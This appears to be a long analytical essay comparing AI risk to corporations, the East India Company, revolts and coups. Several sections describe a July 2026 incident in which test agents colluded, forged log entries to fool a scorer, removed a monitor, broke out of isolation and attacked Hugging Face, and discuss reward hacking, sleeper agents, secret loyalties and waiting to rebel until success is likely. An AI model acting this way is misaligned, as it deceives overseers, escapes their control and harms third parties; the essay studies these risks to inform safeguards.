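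On this view, AI's precedents do little to show that it is harmless. Farrell and colleagues believe that markets, bureaucracies and print helped to transform society in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and that the comparison increases AI's potential importance. They also point out that people had to campaign for the institutions that tempered those technologies, such as libel law and deposit insurance, and had to keep revising them. They worry, too, that whoever owns the models may keep the gains at everyone else's expense, which is a concern about power that doesn't require AI to have any aims.

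In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell separates this position from both main camps. He borrows a joke among AI developers that compares language models to "shoggoths", the shapeless servants in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that rebelled against their masters. Farrell argues that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, because markets and bureaucracies expand relentlessly and cannot care whom they crush. He is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to people who expect a sudden takeover, but he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have little to say about social consequences. He adds that new technologies spread slowly partly because people fight over who will benefit, so the delay is political as well as technical.

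The weak point is the claim that large models are not agents. Farrell and colleagues wrote that such models are no more like agents than library card catalogues were, but the systems that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were language models with tools and tasks. Even if these systems only reproduce patterns in human writing, as Farrell and colleagues could reply, the victim of an attack needs the same protection. Their paper did allow that future systems might be more like agents and would then raise different questions, some of which have now arisen.

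### Where the comparison breaks down

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, accepts that corporations can reason about almost anything, understand the world and deceive people, because the people in them can. It then describes how corporations differ from a superintelligence, but those differences matter here only if they affect a safeguard.

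Organisations outdo individuals mainly on work that they can divide. Boeing's engineers can each design part of an aircraft and together produce a far better one than any of them could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, beat tens of thousands of people who chose their moves by online vote.

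Companies can also collect many ideas and choose the best, but the returns shrink quickly. If men's heights average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of 100 men will typically be about 193 cm and the tallest of 10,000 only about 202 cm. No realistic number of men will include one who is three metres tall. If the quality of business plans varies in a similar way, even an enormous company will choose a plan that a very clever outsider could have thought of. Its managers must also be able to recognise a good plan.

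According to Arbital, companies often plan worse than their cleverest employee. This limit protects the public, because competitors and regulators can usually understand what a company is doing. An AI that planned much better than any person would remove that protection, but nobody has shown that such an AI exists. By the summer of 2026, the best systems had only roughly matched superforecasters at forecasting, an important part of planning.

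Speed is a clearer difference. A company can have ten lawyers read ten contracts at once, but its board takes as long as anyone else to understand bad news. Slow governments have often kept up with companies because companies are slow too. An AI agent can take thousands of steps between two meetings of a regulator. That is a serious problem when all the steps take place on computers, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. It matters less when the agent has to wait for a factory or a court ruling.

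The most important difference for safety is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or leave. Arbital says that even a tobacco company's staff might balk if it tried to turn them into paper clips. Directors may also pass up a profitable crime because they fear prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, for example, the people who arranged it would take most of the risk, while shareholders would get much of the benefit.

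The people inside a corporation are a much better safeguard against some harms than others. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cheated in emissions tests, reaching about 11 million cars by 2015. Some of its engineers knew, but the scandal came out because outside researchers measured exhaust fumes on the road. The staff went along with a harm spread thinly across strangers, but they would have been far less willing to help with something that would kill their own families. That reluctance helps explain why no corporation has tried to exterminate humanity, but it would not restrain a system with no people in it.

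Developers can train AI systems to refuse harmful orders, but it may not be enough if only some of them refuse. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did not join the July attack, and it still went ahead. Copies of one model may also share the same faults, whereas a company's employees at least come from different families and have different consciences.

Arbital's list also includes perfect cooperation between copies, rapid self-improvement and tactics that no human has ever imagined. These are powers of a hypothetical paper-clip maximiser, so this part of the list compares real companies with an imagined machine. Today's AI agents fall somewhere between the two. They are already faster than companies and need fewer people, but they depend on companies for their chips.

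Arbital also criticizes the reasoning of people who use the comparison. It rightly argues that, if the differences matter, anyone who says superintelligence is no more dangerous than a corporation is treating "precedented" as if it meant "harmless". But it is too strict in saying that anyone who calls corporations the real danger is derailing the discussion unless they have first shown that superintelligence is harmless or improbable enough. Legislators have limited time, and it is reasonable to ask which danger deserves more of it, provided nobody mistakes the answer for evidence that AI is safe.

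### Getting someone to act for you

Long before AI, owners worried whether the people they employed would act in their interests. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal asks an agent to do something on their behalf, but the agent has interests of their own and usually knows more about the work.

Suppose an estate agent earns 1.5% of the price of a house. Another month of work would raise the price by £10,000, but the agent would receive only £150 of that. If the month's work costs the agent £400, the agent will advise the seller to accept today's offer, although the seller would gain £9,850 by waiting. The seller could use an incentive, by offering a commission above 4%; monitoring, by comparing the advice with recent sales nearby; or liability, by suing an agent who had concealed a better offer.

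Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks how well these remedies would work on an AI agent. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which products are acceptable, when the agent should ask permission or whether it may delegate work to other agents. The common law normally lets a human agent appoint another only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, but AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could already create its own helpers.

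Incentives are the hardest of these precedents to apply to AI agents. A bonus influences someone who already wants money, and AI agents do not want money unless someone makes them. Kolt notes that developers could do so, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. He adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, as when a customer service agent gives wrong information about a company's policy, and a bonus would not correct that. The July attack, in which agents organised themselves into teams to cheat, showed that incompetence is only part of the problem. The nearest thing to an incentive is the reward that developers use in training. Unlike a bonus, it changes the system itself, but a system rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without doing the work.

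Monitoring carries over fairly well from employees to AI agents. Developers can make an AI agent record everything it does, and they can read the intermediate steps it writes while working on a problem. They can also run experiments that nobody could run on employees, such as deliberately building deceptive agents to see whether safeguards catch them. These methods fail if the agent interferes with them, as one OpenAI agent did when it removed its own monitor. AI agents also work too fast and on too large a scale for people to watch every step, and Kolt cites legal scholars who find it almost contradictory to have people supervise systems built to improve on people. He thinks AI systems could monitor other AI systems, but warns that the monitors may share the same weaknesses. People outside the company have much less access than developers, and Kolt wants the law to give them more.

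Liability can deter the people who build, sell and use AI, even though fines and prison can't deter the software itself. It already works this way with corporations, which can't go to prison either. Kolt wants clear rules for dividing responsibility among these people. Liability is limited mainly by how much they can pay. Suppose a company worth £1 billion is considering a product with a 1% chance of causing £100 billion of damage. The expected damage is £1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only £10 million, and liability gives it a hundredth of the incentive it should have to be careful. For the largest dangers, governments would need rules that apply before the damage happens, such as compulsory insurance or safety checks.

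Kolt also wants AI agents to consider wider interests as well as their users'. If agents served only their users, solving the principal-agent problem would make AI more useful to people like the dozen plotters.

### Whether markets can discipline AI

Competition is another familiar restraint, because a company that wastes its resources loses money. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, works out whether it could restrain AI agents too. Gabor Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In his model each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent can use some for the firm's business and divert the rest to a task nobody authorised, such as gaming an evaluation. It chooses the split that maximises

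m × profit from useful work + score from the unauthorised task

where *m* is the share of profits that the firm's owners can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The agent goes on diverting capacity until a little more would cost as much in expected profit as it would add to the score.

Price changes then somewhat limit how much AI agents neglect useful work. Suppose agents at software firms spend so much capacity on passing evaluations that they produce little software. Because human programmers' work complements the AI's, the firms have less use for programmers, and wages fall. With cheaper programmers, each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more profit, so the agents have a stronger reason to do it.

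The discipline weakens if diversion also increases the chance of a disaster that hits every firm. If that chance is *q*, and a disaster leaves a fraction *r* of output, then

m = 1 − q + rq

With a 10% chance of losing half of all output, *m* is 0.95. If the chance rises to 60%, *m* falls to 0.70. Useful work is now worth about a quarter less to the agent, but its score from the unauthorised task is unchanged, so it diverts more. That in turn keeps the risk high. The same economy can therefore settle into a state with little diversion or one with a great deal, depending on what the agents expect. (The percentages are invented.)

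In Pinter's model, safety spending can also partly offset its own benefit. If every firm pays for more checks on its AI, useful work increases and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and brings back some of the diversion. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checks works better. Firms don't pay for the risk they impose on others, so in the basic version they buy too much AI, though Pinter also gives a two-industry example in which one industry buys too little.

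Pinter asked AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion for now. He sensibly treats this as exploratory, because the models were estimating how far systems like themselves would stray. The result about prices also assumes that the agent cares about the firm's profits, and it may not care about them at all. Without that term in the formula, wages have no effect on its behaviour. The agents in the model only misuse the capacity their owners gave them, like employees who neglect their work. The model does not cover an agent that acquires the means to resist its owners, for which history offers a better example.

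### A company with an army

The English East India Company is the hardest case for the claim that societies cope with corporations. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its troops won control of Bengal at the battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there and in neighbouring provinces. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and still paid dividends to shareholders in London.

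Giving a trading company power over a population soon had consequences. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed a vast number of people, by some estimates as many as ten million, but the Company went on collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that revenue was higher in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

The East India Company's directors also had a principal-agent problem. A letter took about six months to reach Calcutta, and employees there made fortunes from private trade and gifts from Indian rulers while the Company ran short of cash. In 1772 it had to ask the British government for a loan, which gave Parliament a chance to intervene. Parliament took control in stages, through three Acts.

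| Act | What prompted it | What it changed | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The Company's need for a loan of £1.4 million | Set up a governor-general with a council and a royal court in Calcutta, banned officials from taking gifts, and made directors show ministers their letters on political and financial matters | Wars in India, and feuds between the governor-general and his council |
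| 1784 | Wars, debts and scandals | Gave a government board authority over political and military decisions, and condemned conquest | Conquest, until the Company dominated nearly all of India |
| 1858 | The rebellion of 1857 | Transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown | British rule without Indian consent |

This history gives sceptics some encouragement. Parliament subdued the East India Company, which had a huge army, without fighting it. The Company needed Parliament to renew its charter, the Royal Navy to protect its ships and London financiers to lend it money. Its directors lived within reach of English courts, and its senior officers had homes and families in Britain. A very powerful agent can still be controlled if it depends on others for things it cannot replace. AI systems now depend on people for chips and electricity in much the same way.

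But the process took 93 years from the grant of tax-collecting rights, and the Company fought back. Members of Parliament owned its shares. In 1783 a more drastic bill passed the House of Commons, but the Company campaigned against it and George III helped to defeat it in the Lords, then dismissed the ministers who had proposed it. The 1784 Act declared conquest repugnant to the nation's wishes, yet governors in India kept conquering, because news travelled by ship and often reached London too late for anyone to stop a war. AI agents might gain a similar advantage over their supervisors by acting too fast to be stopped.

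The East India Company also shows how much power a few people can buy with wages. For about a century, a small number of British officials and officers ruled many millions of Indians, with Indian soldiers and clerks doing most of the work. These workers could refuse, and many did in 1857, when much of the Bengal army rebelled. The rebellion ended the Company's rule, though not Britain's. The need for human cooperation was thus a real safeguard, although it worked late and with great loss of life. Rulers would no longer face this safeguard if they could replace such soldiers with AI.

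Parliament brought the East India Company under British control, but Indians remained under foreign rule until 1947, so the Company's history is an example of successful control for Britain but not for Indians. For now, people are in roughly the same position with AI as Parliament was with the Company, because they control what AI needs. The fear about alignment is that people could end up in the position of Bengal, which the Company ruled. The Company's history can't show how likely that is.

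The case supports the worry about concentrated power. A small group used an ordinary legal form, hired labour and the weapons of its day to take lasting control of a large part of the world's population, without any capability as new as those people now expect of AI. Sceptics who cite corporations as reassuring precedents have to include this one. Worriers can also use it to show that the danger is real without relying on the premise that AI is new.

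## From new capabilities to the alignment concern

People who fear losing control of AI have to explain how agents that depend on their makers for chips and electricity could come to act against those makers. Their argument usually has four premises.

1. AI agents pursue goals.
2. Training does not guarantee that these are the goals the developers intended.
3. Testing may not reveal the difference.
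4. The usual safeguards against untrustworthy agents fail.

If all four premises are true, some AI agents will eventually pursue aims that nobody gave them, and nobody will be able to stop them. Employers already face the problem in the first three premises when they hire someone charming but dishonest. The fourth premise, which depends most on AI being new, turns that problem into a possible catastrophe. The best evidence so far on all four comes from the attack on Hugging Face.

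### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave each agent a program with a particular weakness and told it to retrieve a hidden piece of text using only that weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

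The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had cheated, so they put most of their effort into fooling the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR infers that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had got its answer, so the agents could have submitted the hidden text and received full marks.

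Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one that refused to take part, and OpenAI describes others that withdrew. But of the 533 agents using the message board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% joined in. In total, about 500 agents took no part, but many of them were probably not running at the time.

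The agents were contained late and partly by luck. Early on 12 July many of them, including the main organisers, stopped at once, and METR thinks an outside process had shut them down unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Meanwhile, other agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. The company then began stopping the tests, traced the attack to its own agents and quarantined the model behind most of it. It reports no effect on customers' data or its products.

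### Goals and training

An agent pursues a goal, in the sense the first premise needs, if it looks for another way to reach it when someone blocks the first. The July agents did this for days. Any competent employee does it too, and it doesn't require consciousness.

The agents' goals were not very stable, though. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent seems to have been swayed by the second, unlike Bostrom's paper-clip maker, which pursues a fixed goal. An agent that changes its goals so easily may cause a lot of damage, but it is less likely to follow a secret plan for years.

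The second premise also has many human precedents. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail, and people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Training an AI system on rewards can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that a model learns by imitating whichever of its own attempts earned a reward. After each round of training,

new odds of cheating = old odds × (chance that cheating earns the reward ÷ chance that honest work does)

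If the model starts by cheating 2% of the time, and cheating always works while honest work succeeds one time in five, the odds multiply by five each round. Cheating rises to 9%, then 34%, then 72%. Developers can withhold the reward when they catch a cheat, but in this example they would have to catch more than 80% of cheats to stop cheating from spreading. The cheats that still earned a reward would be the ones that the developers' checks missed. On an impossible task honest work never earns anything, so any cheat that escapes detection will spread. (Real training is more complicated, and the figures are invented.)

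OpenAI similarly found that one agent, told to recreate a piece of software, broke into the original through its testing interface, copied it and received a high reward. Unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe files and systems outside the task both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. OpenAI believes the messages began because it had trained agents to work in teams on other tasks.

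AI agents are new in how much they depend on their training. The bounty hunters of Hanoi had families and consciences before anyone offered them money for rat tails, whereas nearly everything an AI agent does comes from training. That makes bad training more dangerous, but it also makes repair more feasible. OpenAI is expanding its use of rewards for recognising a broken task and stopping, so that agents can also be rewarded for being honest when a task is impossible. Nobody yet knows whether this addresses the underlying cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists that among the questions METR wants outsiders to examine, and METR's own inquiry did not cover it.

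### What tests can miss

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think that a process like employee probation will weed out dangerous AI. They imagine a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paper clips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. But some employees behave well only until probation ends, and an AI might do the same.

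This answer works well against the fear of an over-literal machine, which would fail early and obviously, but less well against the fear of a system that can detect when it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception.

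The July attack shows how a test can lose its value as evidence. At least 7% of the agents' records that METR examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. These were small, obvious trials meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, but people would read the same records. METR had too much material to read unaided, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

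The test nevertheless revealed the bad behaviour, as a test should, but it also did harm, and people had missed earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. OpenAI says that one of its teams had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but that the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant those signs were.

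Companies still rely on tests to decide what is safe. In August, OpenAI said it was holding back its largest planned training run while it checked how models behaved in smaller ones. Anthropic rated the risk from its own model, Claude Opus 5.5, as "low". The value of that rating depends on whether Anthropic's tests would have exposed a model that behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

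### What revolts show about control

An employer who cannot tell which workers are loyal can still limit what the disloyal ones do. In AgentMa's post, sceptics cite the precedent of rulers who did this by force to whole populations, including enslaved people. Believers reply that those populations had familiar motives and limited power. The comparison is only about how control works, since enslaved people had every right to rebel.

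Historians estimate that captives rebelled on about one in ten Atlantic slave voyages, and most of these revolts failed. Large revolts on land were less common, and only the one that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 ended with former slaves founding a state, Haiti.

Preventing revolts took a lot of money and manpower, even when none occurred. Slave ships carried extra crew and guns, an expense that probably kept hundreds of thousands of people from being shipped. Sparta held the people of Messenia in bondage for about three centuries by turning its male citizens into full-time soldiers. It lost Messenia in about 370 BC, when a Theban army invaded. Rulers can thus keep control for centuries, but only while they keep devoting resources to it and no outsider helps the captives.

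A low rate of revolt is also poor evidence that control is secure. Somebody who weighs the consequences will rebel only if

chance of success × gain from success > chance of failure × loss from failure

If punishment for a failed attempt is nine times as bad as freedom is good, it makes sense to wait until the chance of success passes 90%. A population that reasoned this way would stay quiet while its chances rose from 2% to 85%. So would an AI system that wanted to escape supervision and understood its chances, and years of obedience would therefore show little about what it would do once it was stronger. The July agents were noticed because they did not wait.

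The rulers knew what their subjects feared and wanted, and this helped them as much as their subjects' limited power did. In Jamaica in 1739, the British, unable to defeat communities of escaped slaves, gave them land and self-government in return for handing over later runaways. Rulers also relied on informers. Enslaved people revealed plans for Gabriel's rebellion in Virginia in 1800 and Denmark Vesey's in South Carolina in 1822 before either began.

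No AI agent informed on the others in July, and METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human. Some treated it as outside their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Their silence is less strange than it sounds, because nobody had given them a way to report or a reason to use it, and OpenAI could supply both. The threat of punishment may be harder to replace. Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs because the others might learn something useful. Human rebels have made similar sacrifices, but rulers could usually count on most people not to.

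In these histories, rulers and captives were equally intelligent, and the rulers' advantage lay in weapons and organisation. The histories suggest that people can control AI agents about as clever as themselves for as long as people keep the hardware, the money and the means to shut the agents down. They provide little evidence about whether people could control agents cleverer than themselves.

### A thousand copies

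Rulers and employers also benefit from differences among people. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of being disloyal. About ten will be disloyal. The chance that more than half are disloyal is so small that, written as a decimal, it has about 700 zeros after the decimal point before any other digit. The company can therefore rely on the loyal majority to watch the rest.

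Now suppose it replaces them with 1,000 copies of one AI model, which has a 1% chance of being disloyal. If the copies all act alike, the expected number of disloyal workers is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average doesn't show how dangerous this is, because in the bad case there is no loyal majority to keep watch.

Copies of a model don't act exactly alike, because they have different tasks and inputs. The table is based on the assumption that only some copies of a faulty model misbehave.

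| Workforce of 1,000 | Expected number disloyal | Chance of more than 500 | Chance of more than 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, each with an independent 1% chance | 10 | Practically nil | Practically nil |
| Copies that all act alike | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Copies of which a fault affects 70% | 7 | 1% | 1% |
| Copies of which a fault affects 30% | 3 | Practically nil | 1% |

Varied behaviour among copies of an AI rules out a disloyal majority only if fewer than half of them have the fault. Even then it may not help, because a harmful plan seldom needs a majority. The plan's success depends on how many agents it requires and whether the others would stop it.

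The assumption that people decide independently is too strong, however, because employees talk to each other and share grievances. In 1917 mutinies spread through roughly half the divisions of the French army, which would be almost impossible if soldiers decided independently. The danger of copying is not new either. Irish farmers in the 1840s depended on potatoes grown from cuttings of a single variety, and one blight destroyed the crop across the country. AI strengthens an existing tendency of individuals to act or fail together.

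The strength of this link in practice remains uncertain. About 95% of the agents in the July attack were copies of one research model, and nearly all that had the opportunity joined in. But they also had similar impossible tasks and read the same messages, so they might have acted alike because of their circumstances as much as their shared training. A few GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined, which suggests that circumstances mattered, though both models came from the same company. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving models from different companies the same tasks and message board.

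The link matters most when one AI system supervises another. If a worker and its monitor each have an independent 1% chance of being disloyal, both will be disloyal in one case out of 10,000. If the monitor is a copy of the worker with the same fault, the chance that both are disloyal could be as high as one in 100. Using a different company's model as the monitor should help if the two companies did not train their models on the same mistakes.

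### Oversight without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI without first ensuring that it is aligned. Besides audits and monitoring, they recommend giving each system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible where possible, and having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee the more capable ones. They put the main defences outside the model. For example, requiring two signatures on large transfers protects a bank against both dishonest clerks and misaligned AI systems.

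The AI Futures Project accepts all of this for early systems with roughly human abilities. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But it thinks such measures will fail against a much stronger adversary. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad and everybody else. A good password will stop most attackers, but not Mossad. Agencies that face such opponents therefore also try to make sure their own staff are not enemy agents, which is closer to alignment than to control.

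The comparison with espionage supports both sides more than the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests in that time. Loyalty checks can fail badly, so intelligence agencies also limit what each officer may see. Someone who worries that alignment is hard should also want more control, because a method of checking an AI system's aims may be no more reliable than a lie detector.

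The disagreement is mainly about how strong the adversary will be. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on their claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, and the evidence on forecasting and persuasion leaves that claim in doubt. A bank's rule requiring two signatures works because the clerk can't forge the manager's signature or talk the manager into signing. If an AI system could do either, the rule would no longer protect the bank.

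OpenAI's account of the July attack mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of present systems. The company ran the test without the protections it applies to its public products. It later found that its usual ChatGPT set-up could make its models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. It also says its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own claims, and the monitoring result may reflect hindsight.

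A hundredfold improvement is also less decisive when there are tens of thousands of agents. If one agent in 100 would try to break out (an invented rate), about 300 out of 30,000 would try. After the improvement, about three still would, and a single agent started the main message board in July. Limited access, one of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, was already in place. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws.

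### A new kind of failure, or an ordinary one

Cotra sees the July attack as something new. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved one agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. She thinks the July attack was, by comparison, more than half of the way to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while the company gave them more of its work. If governments and armies had come to depend on those models, control of the company could lead to control of much else.

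Each step in this story is possible, but it is hard to tell how far off they are. The July agents made little effort to hide from people and lost interest when their aims changed. Cotra replies that they could easily have focused on fooling human investigators if they had cared about that instead of the scorer. People can judge the first step of her forecast by early 2027. The later steps require the company to keep expanding the agents' authority for a long time without noticing anything wrong, although it has stronger reasons to look after July.

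Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. A commenter on Cotra's post similarly asks why the company did not run the test on computers without internet access.

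The objection about responsibility is right whatever the agents were like, but agents can be dangerous even when people are at fault for failing to contain them. On prevention, Scientific American quotes Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI security at Meta, as saying that people had run tests like OpenAI's for years. In his view, the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. If he is right, a routine that was adequate for weaker models no longer was, and in that sense AI is new relative to the safeguard.

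Another commentary, the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), uses the term "normal accident", which the sociologist Charles Perrow made famous. He argued that some accidents are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts closely affect each other, such as nuclear plants, however careful people are. Calling this incident a normal accident in that sense is hardly reassuring, and it conflicts with Khlaaf's claim that good practice would have prevented it.

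Better isolation would probably have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, so as a breach the attack was fairly ordinary. But better isolation would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. Security engineers normally build isolated environments to contain faulty or hostile software, and this time the software itself searched for gaps and shared what it found with hundreds of other agents. The alignment concern is about why the agents tried to get out, which the security failure does not explain.

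### If nothing about AI is new

If AI agents turned out to have no ability that a large firm's human staff lacks, the first three premises would still hold, because they are already true of people. Employees have aims of their own, rewards encourage the wrong behaviour, and interviews fail to detect it. The fourth would hold only in a weaker form, that safeguards sometimes fail, usually because somebody did not apply them.

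A badly controlled agent can do serious harm. In 1995 Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, destroyed the 233-year-old Barings Bank with losses of more than £800 million. He could hide the losses because the bank let him settle his own trades, which broke a well-known rule of banking. An AI agent with the same freedom could do as much damage without being any more cunning than Leeson, and a firm might give that freedom to thousands of agents because they were cheap. The East India Company's conquests show that a badly controlled agent can also harm millions of people who never employed it.

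Without the premise that AI is new, there would be no reason to expect every safeguard to fail at once and permanently. When Barings collapsed, its rivals, its regulator and the courts survived, and Leeson went to prison. Extinction or a permanent loss of control would require agents that could defeat the people and institutions remaining after the first failure. AI systems can already be copied and work quickly, which makes this more conceivable but does not establish it. Someone who rejects the novelty premise entirely would still have good reason to insist that AI companies monitor their internal tests, give agents a way to report each other and let outsiders investigate when something goes wrong. But that person would find it much harder to justify stopping the development of AI.

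## From new capabilities to concentrated power

A dozen plotters who want to cancel an election need the help of soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse. An obedient AI could do those people's work, so solving the alignment problem would not stop the plotters.

### Why rulers need other people

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, sets out selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing a leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the coalition has millions of members. Leaders cannot buy the support of so many people individually, so they compete by offering roads, schools and courts that everybody can use. A dictator may need only some generals and police chiefs, and can reward them with cash and privileges.

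A simplified version of the theory shows what a smaller coalition is worth to a ruler. Suppose the ruler controls a budget *R*, has a selectorate of *S* people and needs *W* of them. A rival can promise each supporter a share of *R* ÷ *W*. But a supporter who changes sides has only a *W* ÷ *S* chance of a place in the rival's coalition, if everyone in the selectorate is equally likely to get one. The promise is therefore worth *R* ÷ *S*, and the ruler has to match it for only *W* people:

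cost of loyalty = R × W ÷ S

A ruler with £100 million, a selectorate of 1,000 and a coalition of 100 must spend £10 million to keep the coalition loyal, or £100,000 per supporter. If AI did the work of 90 of those supporters, the ruler would have to pay only the other ten, at the same rate, for a total of £1 million. The ruler could spend the £9 million saved on anything.

Rulers also need money, which usually comes from taxing people's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to citizens because they relied on them for taxes and armies. Governments that get their money from oil need their citizens' taxes less, and many political scientists think this makes them less accountable, which is part of what they call the resource curse. The evidence is mixed, though. Stephen Haber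 and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil income to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, so the need for taxes is probably not the only thing that keeps a government accountable.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove a would-be ruler's need for supporters. They mean AI that outperforms the best experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They accept that today's systems fall far short of this. They fear AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and AI so powerful that its sole user could overpower everyone else.

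AI systems could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a hostile power hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will then carry out an illegal order that soldiers might have refused. Strikes would also be less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could later replace even the people who had supported the coup.

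A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve its users while working for someone else. For example, the chief executive of an AI company that has replaced its engineers with AI could tell these systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could then build the same loyalty into its successors, until an army buys weapons controlled by one of them. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents" that hide their aims until they can act on them. But Davidson and colleagues say that such deception is still basic, and that it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model today without anyone noticing. Repeated inspections would also make the loyalty harder to hide. If auditors have an independent one-in-five chance of finding it in each of five generations, it stays hidden only about a third of the time.

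Exclusive access would matter most if AI became far better than people at hacking or designing weapons. A president who alone controlled such a system might hack the military's robots, disable some and use the rest to impose martial law. A company might have its robots build an army of tiny drones. The attackers wouldn't need to match the whole military, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

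Open loyalty requires the smallest advance in AI. It needs machines that can do a soldier's or a clerk's job, bought in a rush and with an unclear rule about whom they obey. It doesn't require superhuman ability or secrecy, while a hidden drone army requires both. Building that army would also take metal, land and electricity, and the factory would probably draw questions.

### Counting refusals

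The more people a seizure of power needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose it needs 100 people, each with a 95% chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number to ten, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Human cooperation is a weaker safeguard than the example suggests, because a leader who is refused can ask someone else. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. If a plotter has three candidates for each of the 100 posts and needs only one to agree, the chance of filling every post is about 99%. Refusals can still alert the public. Public anger forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor,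 and he resigned ten months later. A plotter with 100 posts to fill should expect about five refusals from the first people asked, and any of those who refuse might expose the plot. If the plotter used AI systems that never refused, there would be no such warning.

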